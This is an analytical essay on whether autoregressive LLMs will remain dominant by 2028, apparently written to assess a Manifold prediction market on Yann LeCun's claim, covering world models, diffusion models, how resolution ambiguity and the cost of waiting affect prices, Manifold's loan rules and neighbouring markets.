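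FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives May 2028 as its median date for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. LeCun's original deadline is also in May 2028, so the forecast implies about an even chance that AMI will have released nothing by then. FutureSearch also gives a 15% chance that an AMI world model will beat leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in LLMs, so LeCun's supporters may consider that estimate too low. But even a win would probably be in video prediction or physical reasoning, and people would still need other models for writing emails and code.

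Other companies' world models are further along but still limited. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before, and that AI agents can spend only a few minutes in the worlds that Google's Genie 3 generates. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, called today's systems "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. If world models took as long from July 2026, when Transformer published the remark, they would reach the equivalent of ChatGPT in 2030. Progress could be quicker, but world models need video of people doing ordinary tasks, which is much harder to collect than text. Some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

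### What people use now

In February, Inception (2026) said that every major LLM in production, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, relied on the same core mechanism. Inception competes with those models and benefits from making them sound alike, but it would probably notice if a large rival had started selling a diffusion model. Transformer likewise wrote in July that predicting the next token is, mechanically, what LLMs do.

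Searches found no statement from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google about how their current flagship models generate text, and no count of how many people use autoregressive models rather than other kinds. A company could switch without telling anyone, but that would be odd when Inception uses diffusion as its main selling point. The flagships are therefore almost certainly still autoregressive. These companies run some of the world's most popular chatbots, so the models that most people use are almost certainly autoregressive too.

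### The best case for LeCun

LeCun's case is strongest for skills that are hard to learn from text. *Transformer* observes that LLMs have been trained on every book about driving and still cannot drive a car, while a teenager in Florida can learn in about 50 supervised hours. Self-driving cars learn from experience, but Waymo's have needed more than 200 million miles of it. A machine that learned about the physical world as efficiently as a teenager would be a huge advance, and it may require something other than an LLM.

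The way LLMs learn also has a known flaw, separate from accumulating errors. During training, a model sees the correct earlier tokens at each step. In a path-finding puzzle, the correct first move can reveal the rest of the route, so the model learns to continue a path without learning how to choose one. Wyatt and colleagues cite work in which models reached 100% accuracy in training on such puzzles, then failed completely when they had to find the path themselves. Reinforcement learning should reduce this problem, since the model has to make the first move, but it may be an inefficient way to fix a bad training method.

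The field has changed direction quickly before. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and within about three years it had displaced recurrent networks, the previous standard, in most language research. OpenAI has now hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. The next change could be faster because AI systems now help with the research. Hiner reports that groups of Mercury 3 agents made Mercury 3 itself 16% faster. A successor also would not have to be trained from scratch. Miranda's group wants to convert existing LLMs into models that judge a whole text at once, which would keep most of the benefit of the original training.

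But recurrent networks also wrote text one token at a time, so autoregression survived the switch to transformers, the field's most famous example of rapid change. Shazeer could invent a replacement for the transformer, and autoregression could survive that change too.

### What this implies for each reading

On the literal reading, YES remains all but certain, since no one has found a flaw that would make using autoregressive LLMs irrational.

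YES is less certain under the central-component reading, but still likely, at roughly 90%. Under the criteria suggested above, a NO would require at least six of ten leading systems to have changed their core by 24 May 2028, less than 18 months away. No flagship is known to have changed yet. Most of the remaining 10% comes from diffusion and from the possibility that AI-assisted research produces something new. In under two years, diffusion has gone from losing to a small coding model to matching the fast models of the largest companies. Very little of the 10% comes from world models, the technology LeCun expects to win.

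## Reading the market's price

Searches found no dated copies of the LeCun market either, so its price history, number of traders and volume are also unknown. The percentage shown on the market's page could easily be ten points away from the chance that LeCun is wrong.

### Pricing the ruling as well as the event

A trader has to guess both what will happen to autoregressive LLMs and how the creator will judge it. Suppose a trader thinks the creator will probably apply the literal reading, may apply the central-component reading, and has a small chance of doing something unpredictable. The numbers below are invented.

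| What the creator does | Chance of this | Chance of YES if so | Contribution to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the literal reading | 70% | 99.9% | 69.9 points |
| Applies the central-component reading | 25% | 85% | 21.3 points |
| Rules unpredictably | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points |

The contributions add up to about 94%, which is what a YES share is worth to this trader. But the same trader gives LeCun a 15% chance of being right on the central-component reading, more than twice the 6% implied by a price of 94%. Two and a half of the six points on the NO side come from the risk of a strange ruling rather than from anything about AI. That risk is real. On Manifold's question about LeCun's job at Meta, the creator leaned towards NO although the dates supported YES.

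The price would also react weakly to news. If a laboratory released a brilliant diffusion language model and the trader cut the 85% to 65%, the fair price would fall by only five points, to 89%. A one-line comment from the creator could move the price more without adding any information about language models. If the creator chose the central-component reading, the price should drop from 94% to 85%, and if the creator chose the literal one, it should rise to 99.9%.

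Readers also can't infer traders' beliefs from the price. A trader with no opinion about the future of AI could also reach 94% by giving the literal reading an 88% chance, an unpredictable ruling 12% and the central-component reading no chance.

### The cost of waiting

Traders pay now and get nothing until the market resolves. If a YES share costs Ṁ0.95 in early December 2026 and pays Ṁ1 at the end of 2028, a trader who is certain of YES earns about 5% in total, or 2.5% a year. The trader could instead put the same mana into a question that resolves next month, and then into another one.

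Suppose a trader wants a return of k per year and has to wait T years. If they think the chance of YES is p, then the most they will pay is

- for a YES share: p / (1 + k)ᵀ
- for a NO share: (1 − p) / (1 + k)ᵀ

If traders all put the probability of YES at 94% and want a 5% annual return over a wait of just over two years, they will buy YES only below 85%. They will buy NO only if it costs less than about Ṁ0.054, which means a YES price above 94.6%. Between those prices, neither bet is worth making to them, so the price could stay at 86% for months even though they all believe the probability is 94%.

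At 50%, the same calculation gives a range from 45% to 55%, with the true figure in the middle. At 94%, the true figure is almost at the top of the range, so any error is likely to make the price too low. Near zero, prices tend to be too high. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a January 2026 essay by a Manifold user called brod, traces this to both sides paying in full at the start. Two friends who bet on a handshake avoid the problem because neither pays until the bet is settled. Brod's example of a distorted price is a 3% chance that Jesus will return in 2026.

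A price of 90% in the LeCun market would be consistent with traders who were certain of YES and wanted a 5% annual return. If they wanted 10%, they would stop buying at 82%.

### Loans and interest on Manifold

Manifold reduces the drawback of waiting for a market to resolve by giving users a free daily loan of some of the mana they have tied up in bets. They repay it when the market resolves. Brod describes a loan of 1% a day of whatever is still locked up, which would return 63% of a stake after 100 days. A commenter on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) recalls more generous loans of 4% a day a long time ago and 1.5% more recently.

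The newest rules found are in Manifold's *New financial system*, a post from 10 January 2026 that the company later edited. The rules limit a user's total loans to 100% of their net worth, and loans on any one market to 5%. Users can also take margin loans whenever they want at 0.03% interest a day, which one commenter pointed out comes to 11.57% a year. Manifold also introduced 5% annual interest on open positions, but soon withdrew it, partly because people were creating fake markets to collect it. Other comments suggest that margin loans soon required a paid subscription. Manifold warned of further changes in the post, so the terms may be different by now.

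Under these rules, taking a margin loan to buy YES in the LeCun market at 95% and holding it to the end would lose money even if YES won. Borrowing Ṁ95 for 100 shares would cost more than Ṁ20 in interest, for a profit of Ṁ5 before interest. The free loans are better, but total borrowing is limited, so mana borrowed against a 2028 question is not available for anything else. One commenter with a net worth of about Ṁ121,000 had reached that limit and had only Ṁ200 left to spend. The user complained of being unable to make much the same trade: "staring at 5%+ returns on 3-year market, and no way to invest".

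Even without a limit, loans could not remove all of the cost. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* works through a bet of Ṁ100 on a fair coin that pays out after a week, for someone who values each day's delay at 1%. The delay makes the bet worth −Ṁ6.8 without loans and −Ṁ6.6 with them. If Manifold instead paid 1% a day in interest on the position, the bet would be worth −Ṁ0.07. Loans help little here because the trader pays the whole stake first and gets only small amounts back before the week is over. They would help more over two years, because most of the stake would come back early.

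A commenter on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) doubted that this matters much, arguing that most users hardly notice small differences in expected return. The commenter thought users are put off long questions because they get no feedback for years and aren't sure Manifold will still exist in 2029. Neither side offers data. Both explanations imply that few people will bother to correct a price on a 2028 question when it is off by only a few points.

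Real-money exchanges can handle the problem more simply, by paying interest on open bets. In March 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both open positions and cash to customers with an average balance of at least $250, so they gave up much less by holding a long-term bet.

### What the neighbouring questions measure

Several other questions have clearer criteria than the LeCun market's title. The prices below come from the newest copies found in searches, so none is current.

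| What has to happen | Price of YES | Traders | Source and date | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer-like model leads on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | 64% | 129 | Manifold, 19 April 2026 | Transformers |
| Transformers lose their dominance in deep learning by the end of 2027 | 15% | 6 | Manifold, 19 April 2026 | Transformers |
| The best language model is still a transformer at the start of 2026 | 97% | 70 | Manifold, 14 December 2025 | Transformers |
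| The best reasoning model reasons in internal vectors by January 2027, 2028 or 2029 | 39%, 57%, 65% | 16 | Manifold, 19 April 2026 | Neither, strictly |
| A state-of-the-art LLM not based on "next raw token prediction" exists before 2029 | 50% | Not shown | Manifold, 12 July 2025 | Autoregression |
| A much better frontier model departs from the autoregressive transformer by the end of 2026 | 39% | 6 | Manifold, 14 September 2025 | Either |
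| A diffusion language model tops the Chatbot Arena text leaderboard before 2027 | Not shown | Not shown | Accrue, 3 July 2026 | Autoregression |

The first three say almost nothing about LeCun's prediction, since either transformers or autoregression could disappear without the other.

The question about internal vectors is less relevant than it looks. A model counts if it feeds a vector back through the same weights at least once before producing another token, even if it also reasons in ordinary text. Such a model could still be autoregressive, so that question and the LeCun market could both resolve YES.

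The closest match is the question about next raw token prediction, but its 50% price is hard to use. The figure is almost a year and a half old and comes from a list of related questions on another page. It may not reflect any trading, since 50% is a common starting price on Manifold. The word "raw" is also a problem, because a model that predicted larger chunks in strict order might qualify.

Even taken at face value, 50% would be consistent with the estimate above that YES has about a 90% chance on the central-component reading. One outstanding model is enough for the 2029 question, while NO on the LeCun market requires most of the leading systems to switch. If the first such model has a 50% chance of appearing, and there is then a one-in-five chance that most leading systems follow in time, NO has a 10% chance.

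The question on Accrue is for real money and has the most precise rules. It uses a named leaderboard with fixed settings, and a tie for first place counts as YES. It also closes soonest. No diffusion model is known to have led the leaderboard, and the best documented one competes with other companies' small models, so NO is very likely, but that result would be weak evidence about 2028. The question had also attracted little interest. By July people had traded about $3,000 in total, and nothing in the previous 24 hours.

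The closest thing to a market price for world models is a FutureSearch forecast that gives AMI Labs a 15% chance of a benchmark win. The forecast is not based on betting, and its conditions are strict. An official AMI system has to beat a true frontier system such as GPT-6 Astra, so an academic paper from LeCun's wider circle would not count. FutureSearch notes that AMI has little reason to stage such a contest, so the question could resolve NO because nobody ran the comparison.

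### How far to trust the prices

Two of the transformer prices are hard to reconcile. In April, YES on transformers leading in January 2027 cost Ṁ0.64, and YES on transformers losing their dominance by the end of that year cost Ṁ0.15. A trader who bought both would pay Ṁ0.79 and receive at least Ṁ1, unless another design led on language in January and transformers still counted as dominant in December. The prices imply at least a 21% chance of that combination.

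Both prices could be right. The dominance question also covers computer vision, multimodal learning and time series forecasting, and a hybrid that contains transformer parts does not count as a defeat. But 21% seems much too high, and it is more likely that at least one price is wrong. The cost of waiting cannot explain this, because anyone sure of the transformer's lead stood to make 56% in under nine months.

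The 64% looks like the worse estimate of the two, even though far more people traded on it. One trader had already sold a NO position because they expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead, which was a good reason to sell. The 15% on the other question comes from six people and Ṁ155 of trading, less than a sixth of the free Ṁ1,000 that a new user receives.

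The internal-vector prices are also odd. They imply a 30% chance that the change comes during 2027 if it has not come earlier, but only a 19% chance that it comes during 2028 if it has not come by then. Perhaps traders think that if the idea does not catch on soon, it never will. With 16 traders, it could just as easily be that nobody checked whether the three prices were consistent.

Prices in thin markets can also be out of date. In a copy dated 12 July 2025, Manifold's question about the next paradigm in LLMs still gave a 10% chance to a release in the first half of 2025, which had already ended. If the copy's date is accurate, none of the three traders had corrected the price.

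LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, provides another example. On 1 February 2026, Manifold's *Yann LeCun's new AI startup reaches $100M+ valuation by end of 2027?* stood at 69%, with 19 traders. A funding round the next month valued the company at 35 times that threshold, according to FutureSearch's figures. It passed the threshold so soon and by so much that traders had probably underestimated it, although a single outcome cannot prove that 69% was wrong, since events with that probability happen most of the time.

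Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, rejects the claim that forecasts need real money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), he writes that an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved it. He has a professional interest in the answer, but the thin trading on Accrue's question also suggests that using dollars doesn't guarantee a well-informed price. A crowd of traders matters more, and Manifold can attract one. Its question about LeCun's claim that open-source AI would become "unbeatable" drew 403 traders and Ṁ220,000 of trading, about 1,400 times the volume on the question about transformers losing their dominance.

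Manifold said on its site in April 2025 that its forecasts were, on average, within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, so it is little guide to the accuracy of a market with six traders and two years left to run. A four-point error is also small for a question at 50% but matters much more near 0% or 100%. At a price of 95%, an error of up to four points either way would put the chance of NO anywhere from 1% to 9%.
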